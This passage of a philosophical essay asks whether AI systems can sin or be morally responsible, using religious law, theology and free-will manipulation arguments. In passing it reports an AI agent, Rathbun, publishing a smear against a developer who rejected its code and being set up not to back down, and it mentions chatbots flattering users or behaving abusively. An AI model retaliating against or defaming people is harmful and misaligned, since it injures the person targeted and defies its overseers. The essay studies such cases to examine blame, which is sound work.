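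Whether the exclusion is permanent is less clear. The note says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests that a better machine might. But it also says that a person's worth doesn't depend on abilities, so an unconscious patient has full human dignity. Abilities do matter for sinning, since the patient can't sin while unconscious. But if abilities don't make anyone a person, a machine with all six of Verschure's capacities for responsible autonomy would still not be a person.

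Pope Leo XIV gives similar reasons in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from an encyclical. He writes that AI systems feel no joy or pain, have no moral conscience and don't understand what they produce. They learn by statistical adaptation, without the inner growth of a person who lives through mistakes and forgiveness. He also accepts that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them, and that scientists can't yet explain how the systems represent anything internally.

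Those two claims are hard to reconcile. If nobody knows what goes on inside a model, nobody can have learned by looking inside that it understands nothing. The pope could still know this if understanding requires a soul and God gives rational souls only to human beings. Only believers can accept that premise, and some of them reject it. Without it, the Catholic case is about as strong as Keshet's argument from meaning and the philosophers' arguments from feeling, which it closely resembles.

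### A law addressed to the agent

Jewish law approaches the question through its rules about agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. Nevins (2019) applies those rules to AI in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. The law committee of Conservative Judaism approved this responsum, a formal answer to a question of Jewish law, by 18 votes to none.

Jewish law normally treats an agent's act as if the sender had done it. But the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic debate, makes an exception for sins, saying that there is no agency for transgression. If one man sends another to steal an ox from a neighbour's barn, the thief is liable and can't use his orders as a defence, because God forbade theft and God's command outranks the sender's. The sender is still morally at fault for leading him into sin.

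The Talmud then considers an agent that can't refuse. A courtyard can acquire things for its owner, because ownerless property that lands there becomes the owner's. But suppose the property belongs to somebody else. Two rabbis explain why the owner can't pass the liability to the courtyard:

- Ravina says that the rule about transgression covers only agents whom the law obligates, and it doesn't obligate courtyards.
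- Rav Sama says that the rule covers only agents who could have declined, and a courtyard has no say in what lands in it.

Nevins argues that the machines of 2019 fail both tests, so whipping a driverless car for murdering a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. People remain liable, although Nevins doesn't settle how designers, manufacturers, sellers and users should share that liability.

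Rav Sama's test is close to the control condition in secular philosophy, and machines have changed since Nevins applied it. He wrote that machines couldn't refuse orders within their operating limits, though he imagined a future assistant that wouldn't take an alcoholic to a liquor store without first consulting a relative or a doctor. Language models now regularly refuse requests. This weakens the comparison between a machine and a courtyard, which can't refuse anything, although a sceptic can say that the models' refusals aren't free because developers trained them to refuse. Ravina's test is unaffected, because the ability to refuse doesn't show that God has commanded a machine to do anything.

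In an early rabbinic commentary that Nevins cites, an owner who hands his sheep to a competent agent is not liable if they graze on another person's land, but an owner who hands them to a child is. So the more fully a machine counts as an agent, the less its owner is liable for. If Rathbun were competent in this sense, liability would pass from the operator to a program that owns nothing. This gives anyone worried about responsibility laundering a reason to be slow to recognise machines as agents.

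Islamic law calls the standing that Ravina had in mind *taklif*, the condition of being bound by religious duty. Jurists normally require a sound mind, maturity and some access to God's message. According to a well-known saying of the Prophet Muhammad, the pen that records people's deeds is lifted from the sleeper until he wakes, from the child until he grows up and from the insane person until he recovers. A seven-year-old who breaks the Ramadan fast has not sinned. But if the child smashes a neighbour's jar, the child's property may have to cover the cost, so a debt for damage doesn't imply a sin.

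In Islam, taklif, or religious obligation, applies to jinn as well as humans. The Qur'an says that God made jinn from fire, that they can believe or disbelieve, and that God will judge them too. So a machine's material can't be enough to exempt it, but it would still lack commands addressed to it by God. Theologians of the Ash'ari school held that duties come from God's commands, conveyed by revelation, so even a brilliant machine would have no religious duties unless God had given it some. The Mu'tazili school held that reason can discover some duties without revelation, which would make a machine that really reasoned about right and wrong a better candidate for taklif. Both schools developed these positions many centuries before computers existed, and it isn't clear what would count as maturity, one of the conditions of taklif, in a machine.

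Strawson's account of responsibility loosely resembles taklif, because it also depends on demands that others make of an agent. But in his account the demands come from other people, who can start making them of a machine whenever they like, whereas in taklif they come from God, and believers can't decide for him whom he has commanded.

### Inherited sin and training data

Some Protestant writers think machines carry human sin, whether or not they can be guilty of any. In *AI and the doctrine of sin*, Driscoll (2025) argues that developers trained sin into AI, even though they didn't program it in. Driscoll is replying to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who once suggested that AI would be free of jealousy and pride unless people built those emotions in. Developers had no dataset of consistently holy speech, so they used the internet, which Driscoll likens to St Paul's list of the "works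 of the flesh", such as envy, anger and sexual immorality. Early chatbots were racist, manipulative and even abusive. Driscoll calls this a billion-dollar test of total depravity, the doctrine that sin has corrupted every part of human nature.

Chatbots' behavior is a weak test of the doctrine of total depravity. Models also learn from the condolence letters and patient answers to beginners' questions on the internet. Total depravity doesn't mean that people are as bad as they could be, so a mix of good and bad behavior is consistent with both the doctrine and the view that people are partly good. It is hard to imagine a chatbot that would have counted against the doctrine.

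Driscoll compares the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, to bringing up a child. But he says it only teaches a model to simulate virtue when convenient, so the model may become "not a sinner but a Pharisee", in the Gospels' sense of someone outwardly virtuous but inwardly false. He once asked a chatbot to summarise an evangelistic talk about sin and the cross, and the summary mentioned neither. Driscoll concludes that the chatbot understood the talk and chose to say what users like to hear. One bad summary can't show that, because models also leave things out by mistake.

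Calling the machine a Pharisee also raises the question that the phrase was meant to avoid, which is whether the machine has an inner life. A hypocrite has an inner life that doesn't live up to the outward show. A chatbot with no inner life therefore can't be hypocritical when it is polite, but one that has an inner life can perhaps sin.

McKenzie (2021), in *Sons of Disobedience and their Machines*, argues that human depravity passes into AI through its programming. He takes his account of depravity from the theologian Anthony Hoekema, who says that sin corrupts a person's reason, will and appetites, and that nobody's life is by nature motivated by love of God. A machine that imitates human thought therefore imitates a fallen creature. But McKenzie also borrows C. S. Lewis's distinction between begetting and making, in which a child shares its parents' nature but an artefact does not share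 its maker's. He mainly fears the people who program and run the machines. Similarly, a nuclear bomb is rightly frightening, but the intent behind it belongs to somebody else.

The distinction between begetting and making helps explain how a machine could carry sin without being a sinner. In a traditional example, a stone can't see but isn't blind, because only a creature that ought to see can be blind. Likewise, a language model may have no love of God, but that lack is a corruption only in a creature that God made to love him. A "fallen" AI would then be fallen only in the sense that a forged banknote is dishonest, since the dishonesty is the forger's.

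Without the theology, this is the ordinary claim that models learn bad behavior from their training text and from the people who rate them. Floridi and Sanders could call such a model a source of evil that isn't responsible for it. Believers add that no human source can be clean. Driscoll applies this even to "constitutional" training, in which developers train a model on written principles, because sinful minds wrote the principles. Training a model on the lives of saints would have the same problem, since someone would have to decide which of their acts were holy.

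Driscoll's standard is righteousness before God, and a model could be safe and considerate for as long as it is in use without getting any closer to that. He could therefore agree with a secular engineer who replied that flawed people often write good rules and that flawed parents bring up kind children.

### A robot that could sin

Furse (1986), in *The Theology of Robots*, was willing to go much further. Furse was both an AI researcher and a Christian, and he thought it possible in principle to build a machine with a mind. He set four conditions for a robot to sin:

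1. It knows what it is doing.
2. It chooses freely.
3. It knows that the act is morally wrong.
4. Its existence is directed, at least potentially, towards a goal beyond this world, and it senses this.

The first three conditions and Furse's account of freedom would be familiar to any secular philosopher of responsibility. In his account, a robot is free if it can list its options, think about the benefits of each and choose one for its own reasons, even if a closer analysis could have predicted the result. He adds that predicting a large enough mechanism might take a computer bigger than the known universe, so perhaps only God could do it. A free robot might also be annoying, since it could respond to a request to do the washing-up by saying that it would like to finish reading the paper first.

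For the third condition, Furse thinks that a robot would need a built-in moral code from which it could work out whether an act was wrong. It is harder to say why a robot would want to do wrong. Furse says that it wouldn't have sinned by pursuing an immoral goal that a human gave it, but that it might acquire such a goal by living in a corrupt and complicated world, where it could have to choose the lesser of two evils. This example is odd because many moralists would say that someone who chooses the lesser evil has done nothing wrong. The unwanted habits that language models pick up in reinforcement learning would be a better example.

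Rathbun would probably not meet these conditions for being a sinner. The record contains no evidence that Rathbun sensed a goal beyond this world, and what it knew about right and wrong is unclear.

Furse says least about how a robot could meet the fourth condition, the religious one. He imagines a curious robot that comes across the word "God" and asks for a Bible. He thinks it reasonable to be a Christian, so he expects a very reasonable robot would want to become one. But conversion also requires God's grace, and Furse admits it isn't obvious that God wants to save robots. To support the idea that God does, he cites Thomas Aquinas's view that all creation is directed towards its ultimate goal, and suggests that an intelligent robot would have a high place in a redeemed creation.

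Furse's last argument does not fully support his conclusion. If God redeems all creation, he redeems rivers and mountains, which have never sinned. A robot could share in that redemption as part of the world without having any sins for God to forgive. Furse would have to show that God relates to the robot as he relates to a person, and an engineer could satisfy the first three conditions without creating that relationship.

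### The golem

Jewish tradition has discussed manufactured humanoids for well over a thousand years. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man doesn't answer him, Rabbi Zeira concludes that his colleagues made it and tells it to return to its dust. Later tradition calls such a being a golem. Nobody in the story accuses Rabbi Zeira of murder, and he is not punishing the golem for anything.

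Around 1700, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten people needed for certain prayers, and concluded that it could not. He reasoned that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed a golem that could count, and he read the biblical ban on murder as protecting only those formed inside a human being. The argument for counting it was that the Talmud treats someone who brings up an orphan as if they were the child's parent, and a golem is likewise the work of righteous people. Ashkenazi's son, Rabbi Jacob Emden, agreed that the golem didn't count and compared it to an animal in human form. On either view, the golem could hardly sin, because no commandment applies to it.

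If the golem did not count as a person because it couldn't speak or reason, one could at least argue that a language model does better, but if the reason was that it had no mother, no machine will ever qualify. Navon (2025), in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, takes the first view but treats speech only as evidence of personhood. In his reading of the tradition, a person is a being with a human soul, which he equates with human-level consciousness. He regards today's machines as mindless and accepts that conversation can no longer settle whether something is a person. But he holds that a being with moral intelligence that expressed such a soul would be a person even if it wasn't human. He also cites the suggestion that the rabbis who insisted on a human mother were thinking only of creatures without reason.

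The premise that sin requires a soul doesn't always exclude machines. Navon quotes a medieval rabbi, Meir Abulafia, who thought that God would give a golem a soul if its maker were perfectly righteous. Alan Turing made a similar reply to religious critics in 1950, saying that people who build thinking machines would be providing "mansions for the souls" that God creates. The Vatican and Navon could agree about what a soul does and still disagree about which beings God might give one to.

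Navon would treat a machine as a person when there is reasonable doubt about whether it has human-level consciousness. He follows the rule that Jews should be strict when they might be breaking a biblical commandment, in this case one that protects persons from harm. It would be strange to condemn the machine as a sinner out of the same caution, since courts don't usually convict a defendant when they are unsure whether he is competent. A cautious believer might therefore refuse both to destroy such a machine and to blame it.

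Ashkenazi and Emden were ruling on the golem's standing, not on its maker's liability for the damage it does. Emden reports that an ancestor, Rabbi Eliyahu of Chelm, feared that his golem would destroy the world and removed the divine name from its forehead, and that it scratched him badly as he did so. The nearest legal guide is the law on animals. As Nevins explains, owners are more liable for behaviour they should expect from an animal than for behaviour that would surprise them. An owner pays half the damage the first time his ox gores another ox, but all of it if the ox has a record of goring. Rathbun's first attack might fall under the lighter rule. The operator was careless to leave it running afterwards, although the rabbis normally required three gorings before they considered an ox to have a record.

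## Does it excuse a machine that others gave it its values?

Rathbun didn't choose the models it ran on or the opening lines of its personality file, just as an ox doesn't choose its temper. Furse thought that a robot wouldn't sin by pursuing an immoral goal that a human had given it. Altehenger and colleagues held that Travis, their ruthless taxi driver, would still be ruthless if neuroscientists had made him so, but that doesn't settle whether anyone could fairly resent him. Philosophers of free will usually approach such questions through stories about people whose values someone else arranged.

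### The manipulation argument

In a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. Her world is deterministic, which means that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to work out that future. She assembles a fertilised egg, or zygote, in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, a sane and self-controlled man who, thirty years later, thinks carefully and then does what Diana planned. In one version, he poisons his aunt for her money. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, sets out the reasoning that Mele builds on this story, which runs roughly as follows:

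1. Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything he does.
2. Nothing that matters to responsibility distinguishes the way Ernie's zygote came about from the way an ordinary zygote does in a deterministic world.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world is free or morally responsible.

The argument targets compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if causes determine everything they do. Mele himself is undecided about its conclusion. Derk Pereboom accepts the conclusion and argues for it with four stories in which Professor Plum kills a person named White for selfish reasons. De Marco and Cyr (2024) summarise the stories in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Pereboom wasn't writing about machines, but each story has a rough counterpart in how people make and run them.

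| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Rough counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to think | An operator slips in an instruction just before a task |
| 2 | They programmed him in advance | Developers write a goal into the code |
| 3 | A selfish society brought him up | Developers train a model on selfish examples |
| 4 | Ordinary causes did it, with no manipulator | Training produces a habit that nobody intended |

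Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the fourth. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision every time. Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, reasons in the opposite direction. McKenna argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the fourth case, and that if the cases really are alike, they should keep an open mind about the first one too.

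Neither argument helps someone who wants to excuse machines but still blame people, because both imply that everybody is excused if the world is deterministic. That person has to agree that Ernie isn't responsible and then find a difference between him and the rest of us.

### Whether the past counts

Some compatibilists think that whether an agent is to blame depends partly on how it came by its values. Mele supports this historical view by comparing two imagined killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, had some misgivings, and deliberately trained himself out of them. Sally was one of the kindest people alive until a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. She woke up surprised to find that she wanted to kill her neighbour, reflected, saw no good reason not to, and did it. Chuck and Sally had much the same values by then, but many people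 would blame only Chuck.

On Mele's account, a value isn't authentically Sally's if she can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza add a different historical condition, that responsible people must have taken ownership of how they make decisions, partly by learning from others' reactions that they are fair targets for praise and blame. Sally did this as she grew up, but the psychologists destroyed the way of making decisions that she had taken ownership of.

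Structural views base responsibility only on the agent's make-up when it acts. The best-known is Harry Frankfurt's, which Cyr (2018) discusses in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. Frankfurt holds that people act freely when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. An addict who hates his craving doesn't act freely when he gives in to it. Sally endorses her new desire, so Frankfurt would hold her responsible even though the psychologists gave it to her. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* also defends the view that how a person acquired their values is largely irrelevant. Holding Sally responsible is harsh on her, but it does take her victim seriously, since she thought his life counted for nothing and acted on that thought.

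The historical view handles Sally's case better than Ernie's. The psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to govern her own mind, but Ernie had no mind to bypass when Diana did her work. Fischer therefore thinks Ernie can be responsible, because how she made his zygote is irrelevant. One could say the same about a model's first training. Fine-tuning a finished model is closer to what happened to Sally, if the model already had values of its own.

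### What most people think of Ernie

The argument relies on the intuition that Ernie isn't responsible, so it is weak if hardly anyone shares that intuition. Cova tested this on members of the public in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*. The first study included 532 participants who had passed a comprehension check. In one version of its story, a goddess creates the zygote that becomes Bill, certain that on his thirtieth birthday he will kill his aunt to inherit from her. In other versions, she is only 95% sure of the killing or has no part in Bill's birth. Half the participants read that Bill gives his inheritance to found a homeless shelter. Cova combined ratings of responsibility, blame or praise, and desert into a score from −3 to 3.

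Among those who read that the goddess created Bill and was certain of the result, 88% scored him above the midpoint. His score for killing his aunt was lower when she created him this way, averaging 1.90, compared with 2.73 when she had no part in his birth. When she created him without being certain, it averaged 2.23, which was not reliably different from 1.90, so determinism seems to have mattered little. His score for founding the shelter was about the same in every version.

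A second study, with 1,111 participants, used a less dramatic act, in which Bill finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps it or returns it. This time, 78% of those who read the fully determined version scored him above the midpoint. Cova then gave 255 more people the story without the goddess. Bill's average score for keeping the wallet was 1.25 without her and 0.85 when she had created him.

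Cova's explanation is that people tend to think everybody is good deep down, so when a manipulated man does something bad, they suspect it didn't come from his true self and blame him a little less. Participants did rate the murderous Bill as acting less from his own desires when the goddess had made him. Mele doubts that untrained people's judgements about such complicated questions carry much weight, and would rather ask people who have thought hard about free will and remain undecided.

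The result is at most suggestive about machines. Participants read that Bill is an ordinary human being, as rational as anyone, who acts on deeply held values, and critics of machine responsibility deny nearly all of that about a machine. If Cova is right about why people blame Bill slightly less, they might not make the same allowance for a chatbot, because they may not assume that it is good at heart.

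### Machines as manipulated people

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's historical view to robots. Most critics point to a capacity that robots lack, such as feeling, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant the robot every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because engineers put those capacities there. In the later *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, they conclude more firmly that a robot can't have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because it is a product of engineering.

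Hakli and Mäkelä grant that a robot can learn, but argue that it needs something to make it learn, such as a reward function, and that it can't get rid of this. Mele allows that an agent could come into existence with values it was compelled to have, and they think a robot's basic goals are like this. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and ends up as a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot with that life story.

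People also start with desires they didn't choose and can't shed, such as the desire to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the kind of influence matters, not just whether it is external. But they also accept that the source of a compelled value needn't be another agent, in which case evolution could compel a value just as an engineer could. They could still say that a human adult's worst acts seldom come directly from such desires. The excuse would then depend on which value was behind a particular act, and a machine might be excused for some acts but not others. Mele stipulates that no unsheddable value moves Ernie to act, so this reason for excusing the robot wouldn't excuse him.

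Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar verdict without relying on Mele. He distinguishes between limiting what someone can do and controlling how they choose. Suppose X secretly makes sure Y can act only in ways that hurt Z. If Y wants to hurt Z anyway, Y may still be to blame. But if X plants the intention in Y's mind, so that Y can't conceive of doing anything else, Y isn't to blame. Courtenage argues that designers do to a machine what X does to Y in the second case. They build the machine to achieve a goal of their own, and they can't be confident that it will do so unless their design settles what it wants and how it chooses.

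This seems to excuse companies too, since people also design them for a purpose. Courtenage makes an exception for companies because a company's will depends partly on the wills of its members, which its founders didn't design. For example, the directors can adopt an environmental policy because they care about rivers. He says manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total. A machine has users and supervisors, but they aren't parts of it, so their freedom doesn't become the machine's. If he is right, List can't argue from the responsibility of companies to the responsibility of machines.

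Hakli and Mäkelä, by contrast, think a company's dependence on its members is a reason not to hold it responsible in its own right, because the members control it. Courtenage's exception also has the strange consequence that if a company gradually replaced its directors and staff with AI agents but kept every policy unchanged, it would stop being responsible for its actions once the last human left.

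Courtenage considers two ways a machine might escape its design. One is randomness, which he rejects because the designers put it there and because it only picks among options that the design allows. Adding chance to the human cases doesn't help either. In a story that De Marco and Cyr adapt from Mele, psychologists alter a kind woman called Paru as they altered Sally, but leave it open which of two neighbours she will decide to kill, or whether she will pass out first. Few people would blame Paru more than Sally. The other way is for the machine to rewrite itself, but Courtenage replies that it would be judging its design by standards that came from the design. That is true, but people who reconsider their upbringing also start from standards it gave them, and this doesn't undermine the mercenary's conversion.

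Courtenage allows that engineers' influence might be weak enough for a robot to be responsible if they gave it only a very general aim, such as making people happy by being happy itself. They would supply a general definition of happiness, so that the robot could recognise it in others, and leave it to learn from happy people how to pursue the aim. He doesn't say how weak the influence must be, and it isn't clear that generality is what counts. Tesber's goal of making a profit is extremely general, and it leaves the taxi free to discover that running people over is efficient. By Courtenage's own distinction, the taxi is free about what to do, but its designers still control how it chooses.

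Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, disagrees fundamentally with Hakli and Mäkelä and argues that a designed agent can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. How hard such an agent would be to design depends on the theory. Under a structural theory, the agent needs only the right make-up, but under a historical theory it must also have acquired that make-up in the right way.

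### What training changes

In most of these arguments, a designer decides what the machine will value. Language model developers instead choose the text, the scoring and the examples, and training turns these into dispositions that nobody wrote down and that the developers sometimes discover only later.

Schlosser's objection to the zygote argument shows why this might matter. The zygote that Mele's story focuses on can't by itself determine thirty years of Ernie's life, so Diana has to choose it to fit every situation he will meet. Schlosser regards this as a kind of indirect manipulation that ordinary people don't undergo, even in a deterministic world. He also distinguishes circumstances that form a character from those that only reveal it. A habitual promise-breaker seems as responsible for breaking one more promise when Diana arranges the opportunity as when it arises by chance. Schlosser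 thinks this isn't true if she arranges his whole life.

Rathbun falls between these cases. Developers and an operator set up the influences that formed it, but nobody arranged for Shambaugh to reject its code, and nobody seems to have foreseen how it would respond. So if Ernie is excused because someone planned his crime, that excuse doesn't apply to Rathbun.

But the excuse may hold even when nobody planned the change. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is just as sweet as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight, and who kills her neighbour the next day. People who excuse Sally will probably excuse Natalie too, although nobody did anything to her. A historical view would excuse both women because neither had any part in becoming what she is. A model that picks up a vicious habit by accident in training is in Natalie's position, and is no more responsible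 for the habit than it would be if its developers had intended it.

People don't choose their upbringing either, but they do take part in it. A child argues with her parents, notices when they don't practise what they preach, and may come to reject much of what they taught her. A model trained by trial and error also plays some part in its own formation, because its attempts affect what it becomes, but it has no control over how they are scored. Whether a model could come to question a standard, and change because of what it concludes, depends partly on how developers design and train it. The historical view therefore gives a reason to excuse the systems that developers train now, but that reason may not apply to every system they could train.

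Rathbun is a more complicated case because it may have written some of the more combative lines in its own personality file. If so, it acted a little like Chuck when he set out to get rid of his misgivings. But it had far less time to reconsider than Chuck, who had years, and its disposition to write those lines came from models that others had trained.

### God, creatures and sin

Medieval Christians faced an older form of the problem. They believed that God made human beings, knew everything they would do, and kept them in existence while they did it, which seems to make God responsible for their sins. Danks and Kirby (2024), in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, bring Thomas Aquinas, John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham into the debate about AI. All three agreed that people sin and God doesn't, but they explained it differently.

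Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, held that God is the first cause of every action, but that creatures are real causes too. When a man with a crooked leg limps, his power to move explains why he walks, and the leg explains why he walks badly. In the same way, God is the source of whatever is real in a sinful act, but the defect comes from the sinner's will. A developer can't easily borrow this defence, because the developer also produced the model's defects. Aquinas could say that God made the human will sound and that humans then misused it, but no one thinks that developers release a sound model which later corrupts itself.

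Scotus, a generation later, put more weight on the will. He thought that even as the will chooses one thing, it can choose another. It has two inclinations, one towards its own advantage and one towards justice, and it is free because the second can restrain the first. Scotus imagined an angel with only the inclination towards advantage. It would pursue its own good as hard as it could, but it couldn't sin, because nothing in it could hold it back. Tesber is very like that angel. Altehenger and colleagues blame the taxi for having no desire to spare people, but by Scotus's reasoning the same lack would make it innocent.

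Ockham, in the fourteenth century, went further and held that people can reject even what their reason tells them is best. He accepted that God helps to cause sinful acts, but he held that to sin is to do what one has an obligation not to do, and that God has no obligations to anyone. So God and the sinner can produce the same act, and only the sinner does wrong. This solution helps a technology company least, because a company does have obligations. If a company and its machine were both free in Ockham's sense, both could be guilty of the same act.

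Danks and Kirby draw a simpler scheme from the period, in which the intellect works out the options and the will picks one. On a rainy day, the intellect determines that you should take an umbrella, and the will picks the red one. A person isn't responsible where the intellect leaves only one option, and is fully responsible where the will alone decides. Danks and Kirby suggest that in an AI system, the developers supply the intellect. If the developers wrote an explicit rule for crossings and the rule makes a driverless taxi hit someone, they are responsible. If the taxi meets an oddly painted crossing, or has learned something the developers didn't intend, the act comes mainly from its "will", and the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby disagree about what should happen when the taxi is responsible.

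The scheme gives too much weight to whether developers foresaw what the machine did. Developers may not foresee a taxi misreading strange paint, but engineers may also not foresee a bridge collapsing in an unusual wind, and we don't blame the bridge. Scotus and Ockham would have asked whether the taxi could have held back. The scheme would also reward carelessness, since the fewer situations a company provided for, the more often the taxi would be blamed. Courtenage's suggestion about looser design carries the same risk.

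Aquinas had another category, the instrument, that may suit present machines better. *AI meets theology*, from Christ Church, Oxford, reports that the university's Regius Professor of Divinity has taken up this idea. An axe cuts because it is sharp, but it makes a bench only because a carpenter is using it. If a machine is an instrument in this sense, it can contribute a great deal to a wrong without committing it.

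### Whether the designer's guilt reduces the machine's

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* describes a paranoid man called Ted, who rigs a gun to fire at anyone who opens his door. Later, he builds an armed robot that compares faces with a list of his friends and updates the list by watching whom he talks to. The robot kills a substitute postman. The paper argues that Ted should be sent to a secure hospital and the robot scrapped, because the robot's agency derives from his, however much it learned after he switched it on. On this view, all the blame goes to the maker.

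That seems right about Ted's robot, which can do little more than match faces, but it is less convincing as a rule about everything designed. Diana designed Ernie too, and if he deliberates as well as any of us, it is hard to see why his agency should belong only to her.

A more moderate position is that the maker's part reduces the creature's guilt without removing it. Patrick Todd points out that critics of compatibilism need only show that Ernie is less to blame than an ordinary murderer, rather than blameless, and that determinism would reduce everyone's blame in the same way. Some philosophers who hold Plum responsible in the first of Pereboom's cases still think he deserves less blame, because the neuroscientists made it much harder for him to do the right thing. The same reasoning could apply to a model that developers had trained to be vindictive.

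Those who think the designer and the machine can both be guilty can accept that plea while denying that it depends on the designer's guilt. Imagine two laboratories that produce models with identical weights. One wanted a model that would bully people, and the other made an honest mistake. The first laboratory is far more to blame, but it is equally hard for both models to behave well, so it would be odd to blame the models differently. Natalie's case supports this, since her excuse is as good as Sally's even though there is no guilty party behind it.

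Some philosophers would disagree, because they think that being part of another person's plan itself reduces responsibility. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that when someone manipulates a person directly, the manipulator's activity becomes part of what produces the act, and the act is no longer an exercise of the person's own agency. This fits the neuroscientist with the button, and an operator who dictates an agent's every step. It fits a developer much less well, because the developer's work ended long before the model acted. When nobody is directly controlling the model, the side-by-side view seems better, and a company can't excuse itself by saying its model was also to blame.

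The maker's guilt may instead take away the maker's right to complain. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will murder Jones. It seems outrageous for God then to blame Ernie. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy at all. Critics reply that Ernie's innocence can't explain why God's blame is especially wrong, because it would make everyone else's blame just as misplaced. The better explanation may be that God helped bring about the murder, which would leave Jones's family free to blame Ernie.

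If that is right, and Rathbun can be blamed at all, then Shambaugh could blame it even if the people who shaped it could not. Its operator had given it a file that advised it not to stand down, so was in a poor position to tell it to act more professionally.

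## What repentance requires and what reprogramming supplies

Even if the operator's advice to act more professionally had worked, it would have met only part of what people expect of one another. Someone who publishes a smear about a colleague should stop, but should also admit it, regret it and try to put it right. Religious and secular thinkers have described these requirements in some detail, so we can compare a software fix with each of them.

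### The elements of repentance

The medieval Jewish philosopher and jurist Maimonides, in *Mishneh Torah, Repentance*, treats repentance as a religious duty with definite parts:

- Ceasing: the sinner gives up the sin, in thought as well as in deed.
- Regret: the sinner is sorry for having done it.
- Confession: the sinner admits it aloud and says exactly what it was.
- Resolve: the sinner decides never to do it again.
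- Amends: if the sin hurt another person, the sinner pays what he owes and asks that person for forgiveness.

For Maimonides, no part of repentance can replace another. He compares confession without resolve to bathing for ritual purity while holding a dead lizard, whose touch makes the bather impure again. Someone who injures a neighbour and pays in full hasn't atoned until he confesses and commits never to do it again. Flogging or execution by a court doesn't atone for a crime unless the criminal repents. According to a medieval commentary quoted in *Teshuvah Chapter 2*, a thief's confession achieves nothing until he makes restitution.

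Even a man who has only upset someone by what he said must go to him and ask for forgiveness. If that fails, he must return with three friends, up to three times. After that he has no further obligation, and Maimonides considers the person who still refuses to forgive him the sinner.

Maimonides also describes a test of complete repentance. A man who once had a forbidden affair finds himself alone with the same woman, in the same country, still in love with her and physically able to sin. He holds back because he has repented, not out of fear or weakness. The country matters because in another place something else might have stopped him. A man who repents only in old age, when he could no longer sin in that way, has also repented, though less impressively.

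The Christian philosopher Richard Swinburne, in *Responsibility, Atonement, and Forgiveness*, divides atonement into repentance, apology, reparation and penance. Penance means doing something extra for the victim, such as giving a small gift, to show that the sorrow is real. A thief who returns a watch and pays for the inconvenience has dealt with the effects of the theft, but he still needs to apologize to distance himself from having set out to harm someone. Swinburne points out in *Stump on Forgiveness* (2019) that not every wrong calls for all four.

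Secular accounts often start from the damaged relationship instead. The American philosopher Margaret Urban Walker calls mending it moral repair. In Wilby's summary, the path from blame through remorse to forgiveness ends in reconciliation. The victim has a larger part here than in Maimonides' account, because reconciliation requires the victim's participation, whereas a wrongdoer can complete his own repentance even if the victim still refuses to see him.

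### What repentance changes

There is something puzzling about all of these accounts. The philosopher Noam Oren (2022), in *A philosophical account of repentance*, sets out three claims that seem true separately but can't all be true together:

1. Nobody can alter the past.
2. If nobody can alter the past, nobody can get rid of guilt.
3. Repentance, which gets rid of guilt, is possible.

By guilt he means the moral fact of having done wrong, and not the feeling.

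Some Hasidic and Kabbalistic writers reject the first claim. The Talmud says that anyone who thinks King David sinned with Bathsheba is mistaken, although the Bible plainly says he did. One traditional explanation is that David's repentance erased the sin, so that it never happened. Oren finds this implausible, and Uriah would still be dead even if the sin were erased.

Another answer redefines repentance as adding enough good deeds to balance the bad one. Oren finds this "even up" view in a passage where Maimonides tells people to imagine their merits and sins as evenly balanced on a scale. On this view, a thief could atone by giving to charity while keeping what he stole, and Rathbun could atone by fixing enough bugs while leaving the article up. But Maimonides insists elsewhere that the thief pay his victim, so the even-up view probably isn't his, and Oren says he is borrowing the text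 for his own purposes.

Oren himself rejects the second claim. He thinks that people can be more or less the same person over time, and that repentance means actively working to remove the part of oneself that did the wrong. On this view, the penitent who says "I am not the person I used to be" means it almost literally, and the new person doesn't bear the old one's guilt. This explains why worse sins require harder repentance, since they show that more has to change. It also explains why the change must concern the particular sin, because a car thief who becomes more patient with his children is still a car thief.

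It is less clear why the sinner's effort should matter. If guilt ends because the present self differs enough from the old one, a blow to the head could remove it, and so could fine-tuning. Oren can rule these out by insisting that the sinner bring about the change. But then the difference between the two selves doesn't fully explain why guilt ends, and we still need to know what the sinner's own part adds.

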